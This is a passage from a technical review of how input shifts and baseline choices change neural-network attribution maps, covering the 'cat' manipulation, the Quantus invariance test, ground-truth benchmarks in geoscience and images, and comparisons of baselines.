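3. Since $w \cdot m = (-2)(-2.5) + (1)(-1) = 4$, the new bias is $1 - 4 = -3$.
4. The output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(5 + 0 - 3) = 2$, as before.
5. Gradient times input gives $(-2.5 \times -2,\ 0 \times 1) = (5, 0)$.

On MNIST, the full shift would have replaced the digit's map entirely, so Kindermans and colleagues clipped every entry of $m$ to between −0.3 and 0.3, which keeps the digit visible. After clipping, the map no longer equals the drawing. In the two-pixel network, the clipped shift is (−0.3, −0.3), and the map is (0.6, 0.7) instead of the intended (5, 0). The output is still 2 because the bias compensates for whatever shift is applied.

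The cat survives the clipping for a reason that a few typical pixels make clear. In these invented values, the desired score is 1 inside the drawing and 0 outside it:

| Pixel of the chosen digit | Gradient | Shift before clipping | Shift after clipping | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background, inside the cat | 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Background, inside the cat | −2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
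| Background, outside the cat | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stroke, outside the cat | 2 | −1 | −0.3 | 2 | 1.4 |

Every background pixel inside the cat gets a positive score because the formula gives the shift the same sign as the pixel's gradient. Background pixels outside the cat stay at zero. The digit's strokes lose only part of their score, so the heatmap shows both the cat and the digit.

Although the formula was designed for gradient times input, the cat also appeared with LRP and with both versions of integrated gradients. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients multiplies the same shifted input by an average gradient, so the cat appears wherever that average has the same sign as the gradient at the digit. The black baseline is the lowest value in the shifted data set. In the example above, the stroke pixel has a shift of −0.3 and some other digit is black at that position, so the baseline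 is −0.3. Background pixels in the chosen digit are then 0.6, 0.3 or 0 above the baseline, depending on whether their shift is 0.3, 0 or −0.3. Inside the cat, pixels with positive gradients get a large positive score and pixels with negative gradients score zero. Outside it, scores of both signs remain, so the cat shows up as a positive patch on a mixed background.

PatternAttribution was the only attribution method in the comparison whose map did not change.

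### Whether the cat would fool anyone

The formula is exact only for the chosen digit. At a background pixel of another digit, the score is the shift times that digit's gradient, so the score is negative if the two digits' gradients have opposite signs there. With the unclipped shift for the two-pixel network, the all-black image gets the scores (5, −1), and the image with a white left pixel and a black right pixel gets (0, 0) because the unit is inactive for that image. A cat would appear in the explanation of every digit only if the gradients had similar signs across digits, which the study does not test.

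Whoever carries out the manipulation needs control over both the preprocessing and the first layer's biases, and has to present the shifted encoding as normal. The shifted digits also contain a visible speckled patch in the shape of the cat, brighter where the gradient is positive and darker where it is negative. Kindermans and colleagues accept that a person looking at the images would notice the manipulation, so they worry more about audio and language models.

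An auditor with the raw digits and the whole pipeline can remove the effect by attributing the output to the raw pixels. Normalising the data can also work, but Kindermans and colleagues say it must counter the exact transformation. Subtracting the mean image removes the added cat pattern, but subtracting one average brightness from every pixel does not.

Suppose the data set for the two-pixel network consists of the four possible images, and the unclipped shift is (−2.5, −1). Subtracting each pixel's mean turns the shifted input into (−0.5, 0.5), the same as without the shift, and gradient times input gives (1, 0.5). Subtracting the single overall mean, −1.25, instead gives an input of (−1.25, 1.25) and scores of (2.5, 1.25), whereas the scores would have been (1, 0.5) without the shift.

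The cat example proves that someone can design an attribution map without changing the network's predictions. We can learn little from it about how often preprocessing misleads people by accident, because that depends on which shifts engineers actually apply.

### Limits of the design

Comparing heatmaps by eye is good enough to spot a cat but less reliable for subtler changes, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that relying on visual assessment alone can mislead. Two different maps can look alike because the display rescales them to a common range or because their differences lie in faint areas. For the methods that should pass the test, the algebra is better evidence than the heatmaps.

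This matters most for PatternAttribution. Re-estimating its patterns on the shifted data would generally change the map, yet the heatmaps Kindermans and colleagues show look identical. They may have reused the first network's patterns, or the difference may have been too small to see. The first explanation fits their remark that the methods depend on network or pattern weights, but a numerical comparison would have shown which is right.

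Six of the study's eight authors had also worked on the paper that introduced PatternAttribution. This overlap is a reason to look at which alternatives the study left out, though it does not affect the derivations, which anyone can check. Integrated gradients with a separate minimum for each pixel, or with the mean training image as its baseline, would also have passed the checkerboard and cat tests, so PatternAttribution stood out partly because of which methods the study compared it with.

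All the shift experiments use one small network. Kindermans and colleagues write that it is convolutional, but the network they describe is fully connected. The difference matters because if they had edited the biases of a convolutional network in this way, those biases generally could not have compensated for the checkerboard or cat shift, and a changed map would not have been evidence about the method.

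The same paper provides some evidence from a larger network, the convolutional network VGG16. Using ImageNet photographs, Kindermans and colleagues compare two baselines for integrated gradients and two root points for deep Taylor decomposition, and the maps visibly differ. They use no shift or second network, but for integrated gradients the effect is the same, because keeping a zero baseline after a shift amounts to changing the baseline. The dependence on the baseline therefore clearly extends to realistic image classifiers, but its size for the shifts that standard preprocessing produces remains untested on them.

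### The Quantus test

Quantus is an open-source Python toolkit of measures for evaluating explanations of neural networks. It runs on PyTorch and TensorFlow models and accepts images, tables and time series. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*, version 0.3.3 added the input invariance test.

The user supplies a model, a batch of inputs and a function that produces the maps. A set of finished maps is not enough, because the test needs new ones for the second network. The procedure that Quantus documents has four steps:

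1. Compute the maps for the original model and inputs.
2. Add a constant to every input value. The default is −1, the shift from the MNIST experiment.
3. Copy the model and change the biases of its first layer to compensate.
4. Compute the maps again and return True for each input whose attributions have not changed.

The shift has to be a single number, so the test cannot reproduce the checkerboard or the cat, or test the subtraction of a mean image or mean colour. For the third step, Quantus takes the bias correction directly from the 2017 construction, which is exact for a fully connected first layer but not for a convolution with zero padding.

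The documentation describes no option for padding the shifted image with the shift value and no separate rule for a first layer without a bias. A user should therefore compare the two models' class scores before interpreting a result on a convolutional network. If the scores differ, the test has changed the model as well as the input encoding.

The test's other weakness is that it has no argument for converting a baseline, although Quantus passes the user's settings on to the function that makes the maps. Integrated gradients will therefore fail if both runs use an all-zero baseline, and the test returns only False, without identifying the fixed baseline as the cause. A user can make the baseline move by writing a map function that computes it from the inputs it receives, for instance as their lowest value. If the shift is uniform, that baseline moves by the same amount as the inputs, and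 integrated gradients should pass on a fully connected network.

Rounding complicates the last step. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks, subtracting 1 from 0.1 and then adding it back gives about 0.10000002, so the two networks' first-layer values can differ slightly even when the compensation is mathematically correct. These differences usually don't affect the gradient, because it depends on which ReLUs are active and not on their exact values. However, a unit whose input is almost zero can switch on or off and change the gradient abruptly. Attributions that multiply by an input or a difference will pick up small errors even if no unit switches. A comparison therefore needs some tolerance, and the test's documented arguments do not include one.

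Two optional settings, both off by default, can hide real changes. One takes the absolute value of every score, and the other rescales the map, by default using its maximum. For example, if every pixel in a picture is mid-grey, a shift of −1 changes each value from 0.5 to −0.5. This reverses the sign of every gradient times input score but leaves the absolute values the same, so the test would return True with the first setting on.

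According to the project's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the measures' original authors have not verified the toolkit's implementations, which may differ from the originals. The toolkit's own example shows that this warning deserves some weight here.

### An unexpected failure in the tutorial

Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* runs the test on a pretrained ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier. It uses the software's "Saliency" maps, which are plain gradients and should always pass. The output is True for 19 images and False for one.

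The notebook loads 17 images, but the saved list of results has 20 entries, so at least part of the saved output comes from an earlier run. The output also omits the shifted model's class scores, which would show whether the compensation worked.

There are reasons to doubt that it did. ResNet-18's first convolution uses zero padding and, in its usual implementation, has no bias. The inputs are standardised, so an input value of zero represents the average colour. After a shift of −1, the zeros in the padding represent a colour one standard deviation brighter than average in each channel. With the standard deviations in the notebook, this brightens a frame around every image by 22 to 23 per cent of the full range. But this error affects every image, so it would probably cause many failures rather than one. Rounding could more easily explain a single failure, if a few ReLUs happened to switch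 on or off.

Another cell of the notebook suggests a different explanation. It counts the pixels in each map that have a score above 0.00001. For 19 of the 20 images the count is 50,176, which is every pixel in a 224 × 224 map. For the fifteenth image, the one that fails the invariance test, it is 50,175. If the code mistakenly checked whether every score had changed, rather than whether every score had stayed the same, a single pixel with a score of zero in both maps would produce this pattern, and the 19 passes would really be failures.

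The match may be a coincidence, and the two lists may come from different runs, but the 19 out of 20 should still not count as a measurement of how well gradient maps satisfy input invariance. Anyone who wants to use the test can first try it on a small fully connected network, where the right answers are known. For example, on the two-pixel network with the default shift, the test should return True for the gradient and False for gradient times input.

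## Tests where the right attribution is known

Comparing two equivalent networks can show that a shift has changed a saliency map, but not which map is misleading. Some researchers therefore build tasks where they already know which features matter, and check whether the maps highlight those features. Their tests show that methods with an implicit baseline of zero assign zero attribution to features whose value is zero, even when the prediction depends on them.

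*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates the features that determine the correct label from the features that influence the model's prediction. A saliency map should describe the network, which may have learned a different rule than its designer intended. Knowing how the data were made therefore establishes the right attribution only if there is also evidence that the network learned the intended rule.

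### A black square that disappears

In *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, Brocki and Chung (2020) added a black square to a random 2,000 of 4,000 photographs from Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. They trained a classifier with three convolutional layers to tell the two groups apart, and it reached 99.8 per cent accuracy on test images.

Because the squares were assigned at random, nothing else in a photograph indicates which group it belongs to. A classifier that is almost always right must therefore be using the square. It might rely mainly on the square's edges, so the test establishes which region matters but not the correct score for each pixel. But a map that leaves out the whole region misses what the classifier uses.

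Rectified Gradients, a noise-reducing method from Kim, Seo and colleagues, gave every pixel inside the black square a score of zero. Its last step multiplies the signal at each pixel by the pixel's value. Black is stored as 0, so black pixels always score zero, regardless of the classifier. When Brocki and Chung removed the multiplication, the square stood out in the map.

The square's pixels get zero attribution because they match the all-black baseline, but this doesn't explain why the classifier put the photograph in the "square" group. The natural comparison for that question is the same photograph without its square, and the square accounts for the whole difference in the classifier's output between the two.

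The restored square is weaker evidence for the modified method. With a threshold of zero, Rectified Gradients without multiplication by the input is essentially guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. A black square has sharp edges, and such a method might highlight them even in an untrained network. Repeating the test with random weights would show whether it does. Brocki and Chung suggest that some maps change little under randomisation because the method multiplies by the input, but this can't be the whole explanation, because guided backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input.

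Integrated gradients has the same problem when the baseline is black. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) shows that the method fails to highlight black pixels when applied to Inception v4, an ImageNet classifier. The paper's alternative, expected gradients, uses many images from the data set as baselines, so no single colour always scores zero.

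### Dark glasses and grey owls

Brocki and Chung give two further examples with more realistic images. One uses CelebA, a collection of face photographs, and a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. This network has no class scores, so they computed gradients of a concept score. The score measures how closely an image's code matches the code for "eyeglasses". Rectified Gradients highlighted the area around a pair of sunglasses but not the dark lenses. Without the multiplication by the input, the glasses themselves got higher scores.

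In the other example, preprocessing moves zero from black to mid-grey, and the blind spot moves with it. Brocki and Chung used ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier, with pixel values scaled from the range 0 to 255 to the range −0.5 to 0.5. A channel value of 128 becomes about 0.002 and 255 becomes 0.5, so for the same signal the mid-grey value gets 1/255 of the brightest value's score. Much of a great grey owl is close to mid-grey. In photographs of these owls, Rectified Gradients suppressed the mid-grey areas, and the version without the multiplication showed more of the bird.

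Brocki and Chung knew the correct attribution only for the black squares. They judged the maps of the glasses and the owls by eye. They also plotted each pixel's score against its value, and the plots confirm that scores shrink as pixel values approach zero. This follows from multiplying by the pixel value, so it isn't evidence of whether the suppressed pixels mattered. ResNet50 might recognise the owl by its eyes or outline, in which case low scores for grey feathers would be right.

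### A benchmark in which zero means average

The harm done by the blind spot depends on what zero represents. In *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021) built a benchmark in which zero is a sensible baseline. The task is to predict a regional climate variable from a world map of sea surface temperatures. Each of the map's 458 grid points has an anomaly, the temperature's deviation from its seasonal average.

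Mamalakis and colleagues generated a million artificial maps with the same correlations between places as real observations. They calculated the output for each map as a sum with one term per grid point:

$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458}).$$

Each $C_i$ consists of straight segments with random slopes and passes through zero at $x_i = 0$. The terms do not interact, so grid point $i$ contributes exactly $C_i(x_i)$ relative to a map with average temperatures everywhere.

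They then trained a fully connected network on 900,000 of the maps. The network explained slightly more than 99 per cent of the variance in the output on the other 100,000, compared with 65 per cent for a linear regression. The benchmark needs this accuracy because the attribution methods are applied to the network, but the known attributions are for $F$.

For each test map, Mamalakis and colleagues calculated the correlation between a method's scores and the true contributions. The averages were:

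| Method | Average correlation with the true contributions |
|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | about 0 |
| Gradient times input | about 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | about 0.8 |
| LRP, basic rule with the bias in the denominator | about 0.8 |
| Occlusion (set one feature to zero and record the change in output) | about 0.8 |

The gradient does badly because it measures sensitivity. Anomalies are as often negative as positive, so a grid point with a positive slope lowers the output about half the time. The problem with the alpha-beta rule of LRP with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ is that it gives every grid point a score with the same sign as the prediction. In one example, its scores indicated that the whole Atlantic had raised an output that the Atlantic had lowered.

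The methods with a correlation of 0.8 all use zero as the baseline, and so does the known answer. By construction, a grid point with an anomaly of zero contributes nothing, so the benchmark cannot show that these methods give no attribution to inputs of zero even when those inputs matter.

A simplified version shows how quickly a shift would spoil the good result for gradient times input. Suppose every $C_i$ is linear, with slopes $\beta_i$ that average zero and are unrelated to the anomalies. The anomalies have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as in the benchmark. If someone adds $m$ to every anomaly and compensates the network, gradient times input changes from $\beta_i x_i$ to $\beta_i (x_i + m)$. The true contribution relative to average temperatures is still $\beta_i x_i$. Over many grid points, the correlation between the two is

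$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + m^2}}.$$

| Shift $m$, in standard deviations | Correlation with the true contributions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

With a large shift, the scores are almost proportional to the gradient, so the method does about as badly as the gradient itself.

### Circles, squares and a shifted network

The same three researchers later used a shifted twin network in a test where the right attribution is known. For *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) generated pictures of 65 by 65 pixels that contain circular and square frames. Frame pixels have the value 1 and all others 0. They trained a convolutional network on 450,000 pictures to decide whether the circles or the squares cover more pixels, and it classified slightly more than 99 per cent of 50,000 other pictures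 correctly.

In one picture, a circle covers 342 pixels and two squares cover 255, so the correct answer is "circles". Relative to a blank picture, each pixel of the circle counts towards that answer, each pixel of the squares counts against it, and the background contributes nothing.

Mamalakis and colleagues then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that frames became 0 and the background became −1, and adjusted the first-layer biases to compensate. They also changed the baseline for the known answer to −1 everywhere, which is still a blank picture, so the correct attribution stayed the same.

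| Method | Correlation with the known answer before the shift | Map after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | not directly comparable | similar |
| Gradient times input | 0.5 to 0.6 | very different |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.5 to 0.6 | very different |
| LRP, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 0.1 to 0.2 | very different |
| LRP, composite rule | 0.8 to 0.9 | very different |
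| LRP, composite rule with a flat first layer | about 0.7 | similar |
| PatternAttribution | about 0.4 | similar |
| Deep SHAP | 0.5 to 0.6 | similar |

The correlations are approximate values for a few example pictures. Mamalakis and colleagues report that the composite rule also came first, and the alpha-beta rule last, across many more samples.

After the shift, gradient times input gives zero to all 597 frame pixels, because their value is now zero. These are the only pixels that should have nonzero scores, so the map and the known answer no longer share any nonzero pixels. Most of the affected methods show only the outlines of the frames, because background pixels now have the value −1 and the gradient is nonzero only near the frames, where changing a pixel would change a shape.

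The composite rule had the best score before the shift but failed after it. It uses the basic LRP rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. Both rules distribute relevance in proportion to each input value times its weight, so a pixel with the value zero gets none. A method that matches the known attribution in one encoding may therefore fail in another.

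The flat version changes only the lowest layer or layers, where it divides each unit's relevance equally among all the inputs connected to the unit, whatever their values. The last step, which assigns relevance to the pixels, therefore doesn't depend on the pixel values. This is the only step that a compensated shift can affect. The resulting map is coarser.

In a convolutional network, zero padding could make the compensation inexact near the image borders, but it could not cause the zeros inside the frames, which follow from the methods' formulas. Mamalakis and colleagues also trained a new network on the shifted pictures and got very similar maps. So the effect does not depend on editing biases by hand, and a researcher who chose the other encoding from the start would see it too.

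Mamalakis and colleagues use "ignorant to zero input" for methods that always give a zero-valued feature a score of zero. The term covers gradient times input and every LRP rule they tested except the flat version. They do not apply it to integrated gradients in general, because the user can choose a nonzero baseline. Before the shift, this property improved the maps, since the background had the value zero and its correct score was also zero.

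*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* defends zero as a reasonable though arbitrary baseline, partly because networks often give an output near zero when every input is zero. A shift can remove that justification, because the compensated network returns $f_1(-m)$ for an all-zero input. Here, $f_1(-m)$ is the original network's output for a picture made entirely of frame pixels, which looks nothing like its training pictures.

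### Zero in a weather-like system

A physical system makes it easier to say what a baseline of zero means. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used the Lorenz-63 system, a standard example of chaos in weather science. Its state consists of three numbers that change according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

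The state traces a butterfly shape, circling in one wing for a while and then crossing to the other. Higgs and colleagues standardised the inputs and trained a network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead from the current state. The network's $R^2$ on test data was 0.9999.

In raw coordinates, the all-zero state is a fixed point because all three rates of change are zero there. It is unstable and lies off the butterfly-shaped attractor, so the system never visits it. Gradient times input on raw data would therefore explain each forecast by comparison with a state that never occurs. On standardised data, zero is the average state. Higgs and colleagues consider this comparison more meaningful, but caution that the system may not be able to reach the average state either. The LRP rule that adds a small constant to the denominator makes nearly the same comparisons, because its scores in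 a ReLU network are close to gradient times input.

Standardising the data in effect changes only the gradient-times-input scores for $z$. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't affect gradient times input, so only subtracting the mean matters. The equations stay the same if $x$ and $y$ both change sign, so $x$ and $y$ average zero in the long run, and subtracting their means does almost nothing. The long-run average of $z$ is 3/8 of the average of $xy$, which equals the average of $x^2$ and is therefore positive. When $z$ is at its average, its score is zero on standardised data, but on raw data it is that average times the gradient.

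Where the butterfly's wings meet, $x$ and $y$ are close to zero, and a small change in either can send the system into the other wing. The gradient map peaks in this region, but gradient times input gives $x$ and $y$ very low scores because their values are small. Higgs and colleagues accept low scores near the mean as correct for a measure of contribution. But a forecaster who read them as sensitivities would conclude that $x$ and $y$ hardly matter where small errors in them matter most.

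### Matching the answer to the method

Higgs and colleagues did not look for one correct attribution. From the governing equations they calculated how the true forecast responds to a small change in each variable, and used these derivatives to build three references:

- The derivatives alone are the reference for the gradient.
- The derivatives times the state are the reference for gradient times input and LRP.
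- The derivatives averaged along a path from a baseline, times the distance from the baseline, are the reference for integrated gradients and Shapley values.

None of the references uses the trained network. At 500 states, Higgs and colleagues compared each attribution method with its own reference and with the others. For the two groups of methods that measure contributions, the agreement was:

| Measure | Own reference | The other group's reference |
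|---|---|---|
| Share of scores with the right sign | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.65 to 0.76 |
| Correlation between absolute values | 0.86 to 0.99 | 0.19 to 0.33 |

The 0.86 to 0.99 range excludes the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which differs from the other LRP rules because it ignores negative contributions. The sign measure also excludes the smallest quarter of the reference values, whose signs are mostly numerical noise.

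A method can score low against another group's reference without being faulty or using a different baseline. If both groups were measured on standardised data, both use the average state as their baseline, because Higgs and colleagues chose it for integrated gradients too. The methods still differ in that gradient times input takes the gradient only at the current state, while integrated gradients averages it along a path. The scores then show how much the choice of formula matters, not the effect of a shift.

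To show how much the baseline matters, Higgs and colleagues repeated integrated gradients on the same network, replacing the average-state baseline with a state at the far edge of the left wing. The two wings had received roughly equal importance with the average state as the baseline. With the new baseline, importance was close to zero for nearby states in the left wing and grew towards the right wing.

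Another limitation of the references is that they describe the equations, not the network, so a mismatch can come from the attribution method or from something the network has learned incorrectly. In the stable parts of the wings, where the network forecasts best, its attributions agreed least with the references. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can have the wrong derivatives and still forecast well. High accuracy, which the sea-temperature benchmark relies on, therefore doesn't prove that the network's gradients are right.

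Building the network by hand can avoid this problem. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) pairs artificial data sets with small networks whose weights the researchers set themselves, so they know exactly how each network reaches its output. This makes it much easier to trace an error to the attribution method, although hand-built networks may not behave like trained ones.

### A known answer needs a baseline too

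Even with a hand-built network, someone has to decide what the correct scores are. One of the tests by Lee and colleagues covers features whose absence matters. Their example is a model that predicts severe heart conditions, for which a heart rate of zero is highly informative. They say a method should ideally give the heart rate a nonzero score, which is right if the comparison is with a patient whose heart is beating. A method that measures contributions relative to a heart rate of zero has to give it a score of zero, which is correct for that baseline.

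Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the importance of an input component, such as the wings of an artificial bird, as how much the model's output falls when they remove it. The known answer therefore comes from the model's behaviour, so there is no need to assume that the model learned the intended rule. But removing the wings means putting something else in their place, so the picture without wings is itself a baseline. The designer of an artificial picture can draw that version cleanly, whereas cutting an object out of a photograph leaves a hole that the network may react to.

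Two definitions of the correct attribution can disagree even with the same baseline. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley give different scores, and removing one feature at a time gives a third result. Setting either feature to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each feature has an importance of 1. The sums used in the sea-temperature benchmark avoid this disagreement because their terms do not interact.

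An example from Mamalakis and colleagues shows that writing a function as a sum of single-feature terms does not by itself determine the right attribution. They consider $\sin(x_1) + \cos(x_2)$ at (0, 0), where the output is 1. The gradient is (1, 0), so the output is sensitive only to $x_1$. They give the contributions as (0, 1), because $\sin(0) = 0$ and $\cos(0) = 1$. These contributions are correct relative to a baseline such as (0, π/2), where the output is zero. Relative to a baseline of (0, 0), however, both contributions are zero because neither feature has changed. The sea-temperature benchmark removes this ambiguity by requiring every term to be zero when its input is zero, which sets the baseline at zero.

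How well the gradient does depends just as much on what the test's designer counts as correct. It fails the sea-temperature benchmark, where the correct answer is each input's contribution, but in the Lorenz system it matches the sensitivity reference more closely than any other method does.

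## Comparisons of baselines in applied research

Studies that compare baselines on realistic models also measure how a constant input shift changes integrated gradients. Subtracting a constant $c$ from every input while keeping a zero baseline is equivalent to using a baseline of $c$ on the original data. For example, subtracting 128 from every pixel makes a zero baseline equivalent to a uniform grey image with the value 128. Comparing the attribution maps for baselines of 0 and 128 therefore gives the exact effect of that preprocessing step. This equivalence lets the studies below measure the effect without building a second network. It also applies to patterned shifts, with a patterned image in place of $c$.

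### Four baselines for one climate map

In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis and colleagues used 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 from the climate model CESM2. The simulations share the same outside influences, such as greenhouse gases, but differ in their natural fluctuations. The network receives one simulation's temperatures for a single year at 10,512 grid points and predicts that year's global mean temperature averaged over all the simulations. To do this, it must separate the shared warming from the fluctuations.

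The network is small and fully connected, with hidden layers of eight and five units. Mamalakis and colleagues trained it on 70 simulations and tested it on the other 10, where its average error was about 0.07 °C. They then explained one prediction, 15.4 °C for the year 2022 in one simulation, with four baselines:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Sum of the scores | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
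| Zero everywhere | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Why is the prediction not 0 °C? |
| Average map for 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | What made 2022 warmer than that period? |
| Map for 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | What made 2022 cooler than 2025? |
| Average map for 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | What made 2022 cooler than the end of the century? |

With the zero baseline, most of the credit goes to the zone between 55°S and 55°N, though little goes to the Himalayas. With the 1850–1880 baseline, most of it goes to the Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, the Southern Ocean and the northern Pacific, and many parts of the deep tropics no longer stand out. The 2070–2100 baseline highlights much the same regions as the 1850–1880 baseline, but with negative scores.

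In the maps with realistic baselines, the Arctic and Antarctic get low scores even though they warm strongly, perhaps because their temperatures fluctuate too much to be reliable predictors. The 2025 map also contains a strong temperature pattern in the eastern tropical Pacific from the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, a natural fluctuation. This pattern gets almost no attribution either, which suggests that the network has learned not to use it.

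The first two maps show the effect of a realistic patterned shift. Climate scientists often convert temperatures to anomalies by subtracting the average of a reference period at each grid point. Because this network is fully connected, adjusting its first-layer biases can compensate for this shift exactly. If a team subtracted the 1850–1880 average, adjusted the biases and kept the zero baseline, its map would change from the first to the second. The scores would add up to 1.3 °C instead of 15.4 °C, and the most important regions would be different.

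Changing the units could have a larger effect. In kelvins, a zero baseline represents a planet at absolute zero (−273.15 °C) everywhere. If the network extrapolated correctly to such a planet, the scores would add up to 288.55 °C. But a real network might return almost anything for a map so far from its training data.

Mamalakis and colleagues read the zero-baseline map as evidence that the network has learned that heat stored in the tropics and subtropics keeps the Earth well above 0 °C. The way integrated gradients calculates scores is a simpler explanation. It multiplies each input's difference from the baseline by an average gradient, and tropical temperatures are far above 0 °C, while those in much of the subpolar zone are close to it. The tropics could therefore get high scores even if the network weighted every region equally. The network was also never trained on a map of zeros.

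For each baseline, Deep SHAP gave almost the same map as integrated gradients. The differences between the four maps therefore come from the baselines, at least for this simple and nearly linear network. Mamalakis and colleagues advise researchers who compare attribution methods to use the same baseline for all of them, so that a difference in baselines isn't mistaken for a disagreement between methods. They add that geoscience papers typically don't discuss the baseline.

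### Twelve baselines for image classifiers

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) compares twelve baselines on photographs, but for its own method, ERIG, rather than ordinary integrated gradients. The scores for the zero baseline match ERIG's scores in the main comparison, which confirms that the baseline tables used ERIG. On the image classifier EVA-02, for instance, one localisation score is 0.1317 in both places, while ordinary integrated gradients gets 0.0529.

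The difference matters because ERIG does not multiply by the distance from the baseline. It follows the same straight line from baseline to input in small steps. At each step, it divides the change in output among the pixels, using weights that depend on the squared gradient:

$$\mathrm{ERIG}_i = \sum_k w_i^{(k)}\, \delta f^{(k)}, \qquad w_i^{(k)} = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}.$$

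Here $\delta f^{(k)}$ is the change in output at step $k$, $g_i$ is pixel $i$'s gradient at that step, and $\tau$ controls how evenly the method spreads credit. Myana and colleagues usually set $\tau$ to 3. A pixel that equals its baseline value can still get a nonzero score.

For the two-pixel network and the image with a black left pixel and a white right pixel, the scores are:

| Method | Black baseline | White baseline |
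|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
| ERIG, $\tau = 3$ | (0.73, 0.27) | (1.46, 0.54) |

Changing the baseline reverses the ranking for integrated gradients. ERIG's scores double because the output rises by 2 instead of 1 along the path, but their proportions stay the same.

To measure localisation, Myana and colleagues rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, cut it off at 19 thresholds and compared the highlighted pixels with the outline of the object. Intersection over union, or IoU, is the area that the two have in common divided by the area that they cover together. Pixel F1 combines the share of highlighted pixels that lie on the object with the share of the object that is highlighted. These are the results for the transformer EVA-02 and the convolutional network ResNet101:

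| Baseline | EVA-02, IoU | EVA-02, pixel F1 | ResNet101, IoU | ResNet101, pixel F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.1317 | 0.2031 | 0.1617 | 0.2419 |
| Ones | 0.1212 | 0.1879 | 0.1568 | 0.2361 |
| Channel mean | 0.1228 | 0.1897 | 0.1556 | 0.2346 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0319 | 0.0507 | 0.1581 | 0.2363 |

The first three baselines are constant within each colour channel, as are two others in the study, the channel median and a random colour. Myana and colleagues report that these five stay within 8.4 per cent of one another on IoU and pixel F1. The largest gap is on EVA-02, where the highest and lowest IoU differ by 0.0105, or 8.4 per cent of the five-baseline average.

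The ones baseline corresponds to the shift of −1 that Kindermans and colleagues used on digits, if the pixels are in the units the network receives. For ERIG, that shift would lower the average IoU by 8 per cent on EVA-02 and by 3 per cent on ResNet101.

Other results varied more between the two networks. A Gaussian noise baseline cut the IoU by three quarters on EVA-02 but hardly affected it on ResNet101. A random colour baseline made ERIG's maps more than 100 times as sensitive to small input changes on ResNet101 but had no such effect on EVA-02. So even a constant baseline can make attribution maps unstable in ways that localisation scores do not reveal.

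For ordinary integrated gradients, a change between constant baselines can matter much more. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs with the convolutional network ResNet18. Its measure, DiffID, is high if the class score rises quickly when one adds the top-ranked pixels and falls quickly when one removes them:

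| Method | Zero | Channel mean | Blurred input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.1564 | 0.2720 | 0.3036 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.2540 | 0.3320 | 0.2884 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.3453 | 0.3247 | 0.3138 |

Switching the baseline from zero to the channel mean raises integrated gradients' score by 74 per cent. The two studies use different networks and measures, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But the small differences found for ERIG clearly do not hold for every method that integrates gradients along a path.

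The ranking of the methods also changes with the baseline. With a zero baseline, spectral integrated gradients does best, but with the channel mean, the guided version does. This undermines Myana and colleagues' argument that their comparisons between methods hold because every method used the same baseline. Sharing a baseline makes the comparisons consistent, but a different shared baseline could change which method does best.

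### Why single maps can change more than averages

An average score can stay almost the same while individual maps change, for three reasons besides the formula of the method.

Localisation scores measure whether credit falls on the object, but not where on the object it falls. Suppose both pixels in the two-pixel image belong to the object. With a black baseline, integrated gradients highlights only the right pixel, and with a white baseline only the left one. Each map covers half the object and nothing else, so both have an IoU of 0.5 even though they highlight different pixels.

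A black baseline suppresses dark objects, and a white one suppresses bright objects. In a collection with about as many of each, switching baselines could improve half the maps and worsen the other half, leaving the average unchanged.

Measures that use only the ranking of the pixels miss any change that preserves the ranking. In the example above, ERIG's scores double with the white baseline, but a ranking measure would stay the same.

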